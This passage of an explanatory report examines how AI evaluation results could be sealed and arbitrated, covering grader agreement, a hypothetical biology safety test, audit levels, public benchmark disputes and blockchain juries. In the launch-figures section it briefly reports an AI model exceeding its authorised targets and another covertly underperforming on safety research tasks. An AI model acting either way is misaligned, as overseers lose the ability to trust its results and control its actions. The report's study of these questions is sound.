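| Study | What people graded | Agreement between people | Agreement of AI grader with people |
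|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 50 conversations under pressure | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Jin and colleagues | 50 answers with dangerous content | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Bentley and colleagues | 90 conversations about suicide risk | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 90 answers, yes or no | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| *SAFE-Teen* | 658 judgements on conversations | 0.55 | – |
| *A clinically validated framework* | 488 ratings of single exchanges | 0.41 | 0.49 |
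| Jafari and colleagues | 360 answers on eight scales | 0.09 to 0.30 | – |

In three of these studies, the AI grader agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. That is reassuring where people agreed at 0.77, but where they agreed at 0.41 it mostly means that the AI is no more erratic than a second clinician. Grades also depend on which AI gives them. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), pairs of AI safety graders agreed at only 0.47 to 0.66. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that the accuracy of such graders can fall to near chance on answers unlike those used to check them.

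For automated grading, the government institutes mainly advise comparing the AI grader with human judgements on a representative sample. They also suggest using several graders or sets of rules and measuring how well they agree. They say evaluators should keep the logs of both the AI grader and the tested model, along with the model version, the settings and an identifier for the exact test code. A developer should seal nearly the same items. The institutes' document does not cover uplift trials, tests that need expert graders, or the interpretation of results, which are the areas where people are most likely to disagree.

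Graders can agree with each other and all be wrong, so none of these studies measures the arbiter's error rate required for the escrow calculations.

### Sixty borderline answers

Suppose two graders in the invented example review the 1,962 answers that the developer marked as harmless and disagree about 60 of them, or 3%. The pairs of graders in *EUDAIMONIA* disagreed on 11% of their items, but a real biology test would contain many plain refusals, which are easy to grade.

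The score stays at 38, or 1.9%, if all 60 are harmless, and rises to 98, or 4.9%, if all 60 gave useful help. The same sealed transcripts support any score in that range, whether above or below the 3% limit, and the hashes match in every case.

If an arbiter decided each of the 60 by tossing a coin, the count would average 68 and would stay below the limit only about once in 70 tries. But real graders tend to be consistently strict or consistently lenient, as the psychiatrists were. A strict arbiter's count would probably be near 98 and a lenient one's near 38, so whoever chooses the arbiter may effectively decide the result.

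Even the strictest reading doesn't produce the second evaluator's 6%. Grading could explain about three of the four percentage points between the two results, and the rest would have to come from the questions, the setup or chance.

The developer could narrow the range before the test with a procedure like this:

1. It sets aside some practice questions, puts them to the model, and has several experts grade the answers separately.
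2. The experts discuss the answers they disagreed on and write a ruling for each kind. One ruling might cover answers that name the right technique but leave out the quantities.
3. The developer seals the grading rules, the rulings and the 3% limit, together with the exact version of any AI grader.
4. Only then does it run the 2,000 questions. Two people grade each answer without seeing each other's grades, and the developer seals both sets.

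Practice questions are needed because good grading rules are hard to write without seeing any answers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes adjusting both the grading rules for a set of biology questions and the AI grader that applied them, after feedback from a biosecurity expert. Such changes are sensible, but a developer that makes them after seeing the final answers can use them to lower its score.

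Now suppose that 40 of the 60 borderline answers name the technique without the quantities. If the sealed ruling is that such answers are harmless, the score is between 38 and 58, which is below the limit. If the ruling is that they are useful help, the score is between 78 and 98, and the developer has failed. The arbiter can therefore reach a verdict without grading the other 20, and the developer can't soften the rule after seeing the count.

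But then the whole result depends on one ruling that the developer's own experts wrote. That ruling could be wrong even though sealing it shows that they wrote it in advance. The second evaluator could fairly object that a trained biologist can look up the quantities. In the mental health study, a rule that chatbots must say they are AI would have brought the psychiatrists' grades closer together without changing either one's mind. An outside evaluator should therefore help write the rulings before the developer seals them. Some answers will still be of a kind nobody foresaw.

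The developer should also seal whatever it throws out. In an example from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, two independent experts check the questions and grading rules, and the evaluator drops the five questions they disagree on. That is a good way to remove faulty questions, but if the invented developer dropped its 60 borderline answers, it could report 38 out of 1,940, or 2.0%, and readers would never learn how close the result was.

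A developer could also prefer tests that don't need human graders. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, ranks human scoring last, after automatic checks and validated AI graders. Such tests would prevent many disputes, but the government institutes warn that preferring them can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score, which may not be what they wanted to know.

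### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who wants more than an arbiter's ruling on one test needs to look at the company as well. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance, each of which includes the access given at the levels below it:

| Level | Time | Access | Confidence | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | a few weeks to a few months | use of several model versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | no glaring problems in one system, but the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust | $300,000 to $600,000 |
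| 2: moderate | months | a partial view inside the models; samples of logs; records of decisions; interviews across the company | can detect carelessness and cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | several years | all models and training data; any relevant employee; constant monitoring | the conclusion is very likely true, barring extremely sophisticated deception | several million dollars a year |
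| 4: very high | continuous | several independent teams; hardware checks; inspections at short notice | can detect deliberate deception even by a company with large resources | several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all leading AI systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Writing in January 2026, they thought only level 1 was achievable immediately. They expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year, and thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 if investment began soon. They call their cost estimates very uncertain. Many of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have some interest in a larger market for audits.

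A sealed score with nothing else wouldn't reach even level 1, because an auditor at that level runs tests of their own.

### Where a sealed record can replace access

At level 2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's evaluations and check whether it followed its rules for releasing a model. They need to know that the transcripts, logs and decision records date from the time of the test. A sealed record can establish that, so the company can keep the files until an auditor selects some for inspection or somebody raises a dispute. The auditor then doesn't need a permanent copy of dangerous transcripts or constant access to the company's systems. The level 4 design also includes tamper-evident logs.

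Interviews are harder to replace. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to speak to staff in safety, security, policy and product teams to learn how the company makes decisions in practice. If the invented developer sealed a release checklist, an auditor could confirm that somebody had ticked every box. But only the staff could explain that a manager had asked the graders to reconsider answers marked as useful help but never those marked as harmless, and they might also mention a test that was never logged.

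A sealed record also describes a system at only one moment. Brundage and colleagues argue that an accurate audit can mislead people later because a company may change a model's hidden instructions, relax a filter, give the model a new tool, or use a riskier model internally that nobody audited. They therefore want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Someone needs continuing access to the live system to notice such changes.

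Brundage and colleagues say that when a company denies access without a good reason, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors already do, and that someone independent should settle disagreements about access. Sealed records could make this easier, because a public commitment shows that the file exists.

### What the public should be told

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators be as open as they safely can. At a minimum, they should publish the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system and settings, the uncertainty and limitations, and any conflicts of interest. They should withhold dangerous test material, methods for getting around safeguards, and questions that developers could train on. Governments and other trusted bodies could see more, and the developer may need the detailed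 findings to fix the problems.

Others mostly agree. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, an earlier post by the government institutes' network, says that non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings, but lists what to share as an open question. Brundage and colleagues would give the public a summary or a redacted report, and the full version to the company's board, executives and, in some cases, regulators.

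Evaluators can disclose some useful details with little risk. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that developers often don't report whether participants in uplift trials had a day or a week for the task. *STREAM* asks evaluators to describe the graders' qualifications, affiliations and training.

ISED also recommends including a confidence interval in nearly every evaluation, meaning the range of scores to expect if someone repeated the test with similar questions. For a model that gets 83 out of 100 questions right, it gives a range of 74% to 89%. For the invented result of 1.9%, the range would be about 1.3% to 2.5%, all below the limit. Publishing only that range would falsely reassure readers, because it leaves out the disagreement between graders, whose results range from 1.9% to 4.9%.

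The invented developer could publish both ranges without revealing any answers. It could say that 38 of the 2,000 answers gave useful help, that its graders split on another 60, and that 40 of those 60 named a technique without the quantities, which it counts as harmless under its rules. It could also say who wrote the rules, who paid the graders, and what tools and budget the model had. Readers couldn't check any of this, but an arbiter could check the numbers against the sealed grades. Outside experts could start debating that rule about quantities immediately.

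## Past disputes over published AI evaluation results

Sealed records are useful only if people argue about things the records can settle. Five public disputes from 2024 to 2026 give some idea of what people argue about. Most concern ability scores, which developers want to be high, whereas the hypothetical developer wanted a low rate of dangerous help.

### Twenty-seven versions of one model

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents, much as chess ratings do.

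Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few developers privately tested many versions of a model on the site and published only the best score. They collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and identified the company behind each unnamed model. Meta had tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for image questions. Google had tested 10. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the same leaderboard, and they began investigating the site after noticing that one of their models seldom appeared in comparisons.

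The two sides disagreed most about how much this practice raises a score. The paper's simulation isn't much help, because the text gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. More versions should give a larger gain, so the two figures can't come from the same assumptions. In a real test, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model under different names, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

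Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated that a developer that tests 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes come in. It also said that the difference between the two identical copies was ordinary noise because their margins of error overlapped.

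That is true, but a developer that publishes its best score benefits from this noise. The copies' margins of error were about 21 points either way. If those are the usual 95% ranges, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. More votes would shrink that error, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with Arena's figure of 11. Arena also has a fair point that if the versions really differ in quality, picking the best one is a sensible use of a test, and most of its higher score is real.

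Singh and colleagues also objected to how much data the large developers received, since developers learn from every comparison what users ask. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data. Training a model partly on such data raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena answered that the related test has only 500 questions and uses an AI grader, so the result is weak evidence of how human voters would score the model.

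Nobody ruled on the dispute. The researchers wanted every score published permanently, including those of private versions, and suggested a limit of perhaps three versions at a time. Arena instead promised to state explicitly that developers may test several versions, and to mark a score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes come in after release. The label applies only if a developer tested more than 10 versions in parallel, so it wouldn't apply to Google, which tested 10. The later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* keeps the count of 27.

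A commitment from Meta to its winning score would have achieved nothing, because the score was genuine. A commitment from Arena would have been more useful, because Arena had every private score. It could have regularly published the root of a Merkle tree over its whole log without revealing anything about unreleased models. An auditor could then have opened Meta's entries and confirmed the number of versions without collecting comparisons from the site. The auditor could also have calculated the gain from the real scores instead of a simulation, though people would still have disagreed about whether the practice was fair.

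A published hash might also have settled the dispute over Llama 4 in minutes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that critics accused Meta of publishing results from an internal version instead of the one it released, and that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged them. Meta made Llama 4's weights public, so if it had also published a hash of the weights behind each score, anyone could have hashed the download and compared the two. A mismatch wouldn't have proved cheating, since converting the file to another format also changes its hash, but Meta would have had to explain it.

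### A test that the developer paid for

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems then learned that OpenAI had paid for the work.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, but would get only the problems for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement publicly, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch accepted that it should have done so more systematically.

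In a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he added that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the problems for which OpenAI didn't have solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

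When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and measured a score of about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger setup, more computing power, or a different selection of problems. The released o3 was also a different version from the one OpenAI had tested in December.

If OpenAI had sealed the weights, the list of problems, the setup and the computing budget in December, an auditor could have explained most of this gap by repeating the 25% run and then changing one item at a time until the score fell to 10%.

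Showing that OpenAI hadn't used the solutions would have been much harder. An auditor could search sealed training data for the problems, but might miss a reworded copy. OpenAI could also have used the problems to choose between model versions without training on them. Keeping some solutions from the developer is a better safeguard, though 50 problems give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model with a true rate of 25% would usually score between about 13% and 37% on a set that size.

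Sealing the contract wouldn't have helped the contributors either. They wanted to know who was paying before they wrote problems, and they had no reason to start a dispute until they learned of OpenAI's role.

Leading models have since scored far higher on FrontierMath. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for a model released in September 2026, reports 98% on the hardest tier.

### Tests that rejected correct answers

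SWE-bench gives a model a reported fault or a requested change from a real software project, then runs tests on the code the model writes. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 that seemed sound. The company published the set in August 2024, and developers soon quoted their models' scores on it in nearly every major release.

In the first dispute, according to Reiter (2025), Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 model on the test and got a much lower score than the company had published, because OpenAI had set up the test differently. Reiter allows that OpenAI could perhaps justify its changes, but says the changes made comparisons with other systems meaningless.

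In February 2026 OpenAI itself turned against the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems:

- In 49 of them, the tests insisted on details that the task didn't require. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the task, so correct solutions failed.
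- In 26, the tests checked for additional features that the task didn't mention.
- The other 7 had various other faults.

OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500. But even the 82 known cases are 16.4% of the full test. A model that failed only those would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%, so the test had little left to measure.

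The models' training data had also included some of the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a setting that the task never mentioned, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it passed because it had memorised the setting from the software's release notes.

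OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro, which it later audited too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. An automated review, with a researcher making the final decision, counted 200 broken tasks, while a panel of engineers counted 249. The two reviews overlapped on what was wrong in 74% of cases, so even people looking for faults in computer-graded tests disagree, as graders do elsewhere.

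OpenAI competes on these tests, so it isn't a neutral judge of them. But it had helped create the first and recommended the second, and it did not obviously benefit from admitting that both were flawed.

Even if every developer had sealed its SWE-bench results and every commitment had opened correctly, the scores would have been just as misleading. A rerun would have rejected the same correct solutions. Sealed copies of the code each model wrote would have let someone regrade the old solutions after repairing the tests, without needing the old models.

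Keeping the problems and tests private would have made models less likely to memorise the answers, but it would also have prevented outsiders from noticing that a test checked for "get_annotation". A developer that seals a test for years should therefore have someone independent check the questions and the grading program at the start, because a flaw found only in a dispute may already have affected many decisions.

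### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games with no instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing. Its score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. For most of 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, ran every model through the same plain setup, or harness.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, and OpenAI objected. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and to summarise old material instead of deleting it, as it does in its own products. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3%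 to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize responded that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one, which was also cheaper to run. With its reasoning turned off, Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapted harness, far above its best standard result. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports similar gaps for two later models:

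| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The dispute ended in a sensible compromise. ARC Prize now reports both results, reasoning that the standard setup compares models under equal conditions, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. But ARC Prize's own summary table lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 100% for GPT-6.2 in one column without naming the setup. When Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits that its own coverage did too. Under the same setup as Sol, Astra scored 62.7%.

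Nobody in this dispute thought a score was false. A developer could have sealed "100%" in advance, and the commitment would have opened correctly, but readers would still not have known that the same model scores 70.3% in another setup. A developer therefore needs to seal the setup as well as the score, and to give the public at least a plain description of the setup along with the score.

Testing rules need dates as well. ARC Prize's testing policy caps each run at $10,000, but every Astra run in its published results cost more than $17,000. The foundation may have changed the cap or made an exception. If an evaluator commits to its rules before each test, it can later show which version applied.

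In the invented dispute, the second evaluator's 6% is about 3.2 times the developer's 1.9%. The two settings multiplied Sol's score by about 2.9, so a difference in setup could plausibly account for most of a gap like that, although puzzle games aren't dangerous biology. The incentive is reversed in a safety test, where a developer that wants a low score has reason to prefer the plainer setup. If customers can use the adapted features, as they can with OpenAI's, the higher score is more relevant for judging danger.

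### Safety-related figures that changed on launch day

The closest case here to a dispute over a safety evaluation also involved GPT-6 Astra. TNW reports that Emily Forlini of *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement and found that the company had changed five figures after publishing it. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it states something false as fact, first appeared as 4.2%, changed to 2% by that afternoon, and later changed back. OpenAI also changed the older Sol model's score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell, and the company said it was looking into changing the score back.

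OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the version of the model, the setup and the run. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more critical. They used the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves, and complained that OpenAI's documentation didn't give the number of items in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI thought the changes were more innocent, because versions and grading often change in the last hours before a launch. Chen suggested that companies say what they changed whenever they revise a published figure.

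The number of items would help in judging OpenAI's explanation. Chance could easily explain the difference between 4.2% and 2% if there were 100 items, but if there were 5,000, something else almost certainly changed.

The archived copies served as a crude commitment to the announcement. They proved that the figures had changed, but not why. If OpenAI had sealed a numbered log of its runs before the launch, with the transcripts and model version for each, an auditor could have found out whether the 2% came from another run, another version or a typing mistake. A prior commitment would have settled this dispute more completely than the other four.

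The announcement also made a bolder safety claim. OpenAI reports that in a new test of whether a model stays within its authorised targets, Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond them 48% of the time, and Astra never did. Two months later, *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discussed evidence that Astra misbehaves in a different way. Both findings can be correct, and disclosing the transcripts of OpenAI's test would have revealed nothing about tasks outside it.

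### What people were arguing about

The table sorts the disputes by what was at issue. "Main" marks the central question and "part" a secondary one. Another reader might fill in some cells differently.

| Dispute | Which model | Which runs | Which setup | Whether the test was sound | What the score means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | part | main | – | part | part |
| FrontierMath | part | – | part | main | – |
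| SWE-bench Verified | – | – | part | main | part |
| ARC-AGI-3 | – | – | main | – | part |
| GPT-6 Astra's launch figures | – | main | part | part | part |

A complete sealed record can be used to answer questions about the model, the runs and the setup. Those questions were central to three of the five disputes. In one of them, ARC Prize had already published its setups, so a commitment would have added little. Sealing would have helped most in the other two, Chatbot Arena and the launch figures, but both would have required a log of every run, not only the result the developer chose to publish.

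The five cases show that each of these problems happens, but not how common any of them is. All five drew public attention, and they came to light because outsiders had a source of evidence: comparisons on a public website, contributors who could talk, published test code, a second score, or an old copy of a web page. If a developer hid its material well enough, there may have been no dispute to record. The cases are therefore not enough to estimate what share of disputes a commitment would settle.

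These disputes are also poor evidence about arbiters, because none went to one. Arena and ARC Prize changed what they publish, OpenAI abandoned two tests, and some figures returned to their earlier values. None of the disputes required anyone to read dangerous transcripts, either.

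## How existing escrow and arbitration systems work when disputes come

Evidence on how arbiters perform has to come from outside AI. Software suppliers and courts have handled secret material for decades, and some blockchain systems pay strangers to vote on disputed facts.

### Source code left with a third party

In software escrow, a supplier gives an agent the source code to hold, which is the version of the software that programmers write and read. A contract lists the events that allow its release to the customer, typically the supplier's bankruptcy or failure to maintain the software. The customer would then need the source code to fix faults, because businesses usually buy software in a form that computers can run but programmers can't easily change.

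A release usually goes as follows:

1. The customer tells the agent that one of the listed events has happened.
2. The agent informs the supplier, which has a fixed period, often ten business days, to object.
3. If the supplier doesn't object, the agent hands over the code. If it does, the agent keeps the code until the two sides agree or an arbitrator or court decides.

A supplier can delay the release of escrowed material just by objecting. A bankruptcy is hard to deny, but two companies can argue for months about whether maintenance was bad enough to count as a failure. A contract for sealed results should therefore name an event that outsiders can observe, such as a qualified evaluator reporting a rate of 3% or more. If the event were "the developer misreported its score", the parties would have to settle the whole dispute before anyone could open the evidence.

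The deposit may also turn out to be useless because the supplier left out a component or the build instructions. Escrow agents sell checks for this, from a list of the files to a full rebuild on a clean machine. Companies that sell these checks have said that most deposits they examine are incomplete, but they profit from saying so, and customers may order checks mainly when they are already suspicious. Independent figures on how many deposits are incomplete, or how often suppliers contest a release, are hard to find.

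In 2005 North Carolina required makers of voting machines to put their software in escrow, after machines in one county lost more than 4,000 votes. Diebold, a large supplier, told a court that it couldn't deposit everything the law covered because its machines also ran other companies' software, including Microsoft Windows. The judge wouldn't exempt it in advance, and Diebold withdrew from the state rather than make the full deposit. An AI developer could have the same problem if its test relied on another company's search engine or grading model, because it could seal only a record of what they returned.

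The invented developer could have an auditor test its deposit before it announces the 1.9%. The auditor would load the sealed weights, software and settings onto clean machines at the developer's premises and rerun 60 of the 2,000 transcripts in an exact mode. If the developer had forgotten to seal a filter that changed 5% of the answers, the auditor would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch. The developer could correct the omission then, but a year later the engineers who knew about the filter might have left.

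### Juries paid to agree

Kleros, the online jury that Schwartzbach considered as an arbiter, runs on a blockchain. People who want to be jurors deposit Kleros tokens, and a program draws jurors at random, with a larger deposit giving a better chance of selection. The jurors look at the evidence and vote. Those in the majority earn a fee and share the tokens that the minority loses from its deposits. Either party can pay to appeal to a jury about twice as large.

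The program cannot determine which side is right. It relies on a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. If the truth is obvious, a juror does best by voting for it. But a juror who expects the others to misread a rule can expect to lose money by voting correctly.

Ordinary courts can give such a ruling legal force. In 2021 a Mexican court enforced an award over unpaid rent in which a human arbitrator had adopted a Kleros jury's decision. A dispute over a lease is much easier to judge this way than one over a dangerous transcript, because anonymous jurors can read a lease without endangering anyone.

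UMA, a similar system, has a much longer public record of large disputes, because the betting site Polymarket uses it to decide contested bets. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes the basic process, to which Polymarket adds a second round:

1. Somebody proposes an outcome and deposits a bond. If nobody challenges the proposal within a set period, between two hours and two days, it stands.
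2. A first challenge normally resets the question, and somebody makes a new proposal. A second challenge sends the question to the holders of UMA's token.
3. Each voter publishes a commitment to a vote and opens it later, so nobody can copy the others. Votes count in proportion to the tokens behind them, and voters on the losing side forfeit some of theirs. This takes 48 to 96 hours.

Few questions on Polymarket are disputed. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes, or about 1%. Many disputes are also simple. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the challenges they studied concerned proposals submitted too early.

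### The minerals deal and the suit

In March 2025, a Polymarket bet with about $7 million in trades asked whether Ukraine would agree to a US minerals deal before April. Somebody proposed resolving it as "Yes" although the two countries had reached no qualifying agreement. Somebody else challenged the proposal, but token holders voted to uphold it. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* reports an allegation that a single holder cast 5 million tokens from three wallets, about 25% of the votes. Polymarket conceded that the bet had "resolved against the expectations of our users" but didn't refund the losers, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

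Even if the allegation is true, that holder couldn't have decided the vote alone. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain betting markets, gives the threshold for passing as 65%. If the same threshold applied in March, other voters supplied most of the winning share. One reason, the survey suggests, is that voters may be afraid to support the truth when large holders visibly back a wrong answer early on. Sealed votes should reduce this fear, but a large holder can still tell everyone how they will vote. Bloomberg's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes anonymous traders arguing over outcomes in an online chatroom.

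The larger dispute came that summer, over the question "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" Ukraine's president had attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. As Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, some bettors called this a suit, while others objected that it lacked a tie or a matching set. The question went to three votes:

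| Dispute | Winning answer | Share for the winner | Share for "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | not yet | 92.74% | 7.26% |
| 30 June | not yet | 93.76% | 6.00% |
| 4 July | no | 93.25% | 5.44% |

The figures come from Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. The bet settled as "No" on 8 July, after $242 million in trades.

The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that critics compared the total value of UMA's tokens, $95 million, with the market's larger trading volume. That comparison exaggerates the danger, because trading volume counts the same money each time it changes hands. The danger depends on how much an attacker could win by forcing the wrong outcome. Liu and colleagues argue that the tokens an attacker would need to control the vote, and would then lose, should be worth at least that much.

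UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied that anyone had manipulated the suit vote. He told Tim Craig of DL News that voters "have a strong incentive to follow Polymarket's rules" for the sake of the system's long-term health. On this reasoning, a corrupt ruling would make the voters' own tokens less valuable. Liu and colleagues reply that this loss doesn't depend on how much a voter can gain from a particular bet, and that it doesn't compensate the people cheated.

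There is no proof of manipulation in the suit dispute, and "No" was a defensible answer. But the 93% agreement came from people who lose money by disagreeing, so it is much weaker evidence than the same level of agreement among experts who graded separately.

### Voters with money on the outcome

In a May 2026 analysis, *The Wall Street Journal* linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts, as Chepkova (2026) reports in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. The ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most disputes.

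One prominent voter, known as Scout, admitted to regularly voting on bets they had a stake in. Scout told the newspaper that the choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest" and "morons with no conflict of interest". Lambur had earlier told DL News that voters with large positions in ambiguous bets "are generally treated with suspicion", but they can still vote.

Polymarket hasn't always accepted UMA's decisions. In 2024, on a bet worth a little over $1 million, UMA's voters found too little evidence that Donald Trump's son Barron had helped create a cryptocurrency. Polymarket objected and promised its own "near-term solution", according to DL News. A year later, the people who lost money on the minerals deal got no such help. If anyone can override an arbiter, the contract should specify who can do it and on what grounds.

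Nechepurenko describes a newer version of UMA's software that can restrict who may propose an outcome. This should reduce premature proposals, but the same people still vote. Disputes have become more common. Outlook Money's *How nine crypto wallets influence billion dollar Polymarket disputes*, citing Bloomberg, counts 230 contracts settled by vote in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier. A lawsuit against Polymarket alleges that its process is open to manipulation (Vigna 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*). In October 2026 Polymarket was testing new contracts with "modular oracles", meaning separate components for deciding outcomes (Smith, *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets*). These may or may not change who decides.

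Many of the largest disputes are about the meaning of one word. A $345 million Polymarket bet on peace with Iran stalled because bettors disagreed about whether an interim agreement was "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Another bet, worth $59 million, was on whether Polymarket itself would launch in the US. The company had quietly opened to a few testers, and Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes the argument over whether that counted as going "live". The phrase "useful help" in a biology test of an AI model could easily cause a similar dispute.

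Polymarket often adds to its rules after a bet opens. Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications, most of them issued before anyone proposed an outcome. The hypothetical developer may also need to clarify its sealed grading rules when it gets an answer nobody foresaw. It should date each clarification and seal it alongside the original rules, so an arbiter can see whether the developer wrote it before or after learning the score.

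### Could a program or a second panel do better?

Wen and colleagues asked five AI models to decide 259 disputed Polymarket questions using only information from before each vote. The best model gave the same answer as UMA in 232 cases, or 89.6%. This figure measures accuracy only if UMA's rulings were all correct, because the study used them as its answer key. It would have marked a model correct for agreeing with the voters about the minerals deal, for example. The study therefore doesn't provide the error rate needed to set the wagers in an escrow.

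The models were much worse at predicting from a bet's rules whether it would lead to a dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from events and conflicting reports, not from unclear wording. But the models may have been bad at spotting unclear wording, and the arguments over "suit" and "permanent" suggest that wording matters.

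Liu and colleagues propose keeping the token vote but letting anyone who posts a bond appeal to a trusted second panel. If the panel finds that the voters were wrong, the voters' stakes go to the people they harmed. In simulations with past Polymarket data, 99% of the bets that the system accepted needed at most about $120 in rewards to attract enough voters, under the researchers' middle estimate of what checking costs.

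The invented developer might gain $10 million from a false score, so the voters who could force a wrong ruling would need at least $10 million at risk between them. Few biology experts could afford that. Taking their money would also be unfair in a judgement dispute, because the second panel might only be reading the same answers more strictly. Paying experts a fixed fee that doesn't depend on how they rule would make more sense.

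### How courts handle secret evidence

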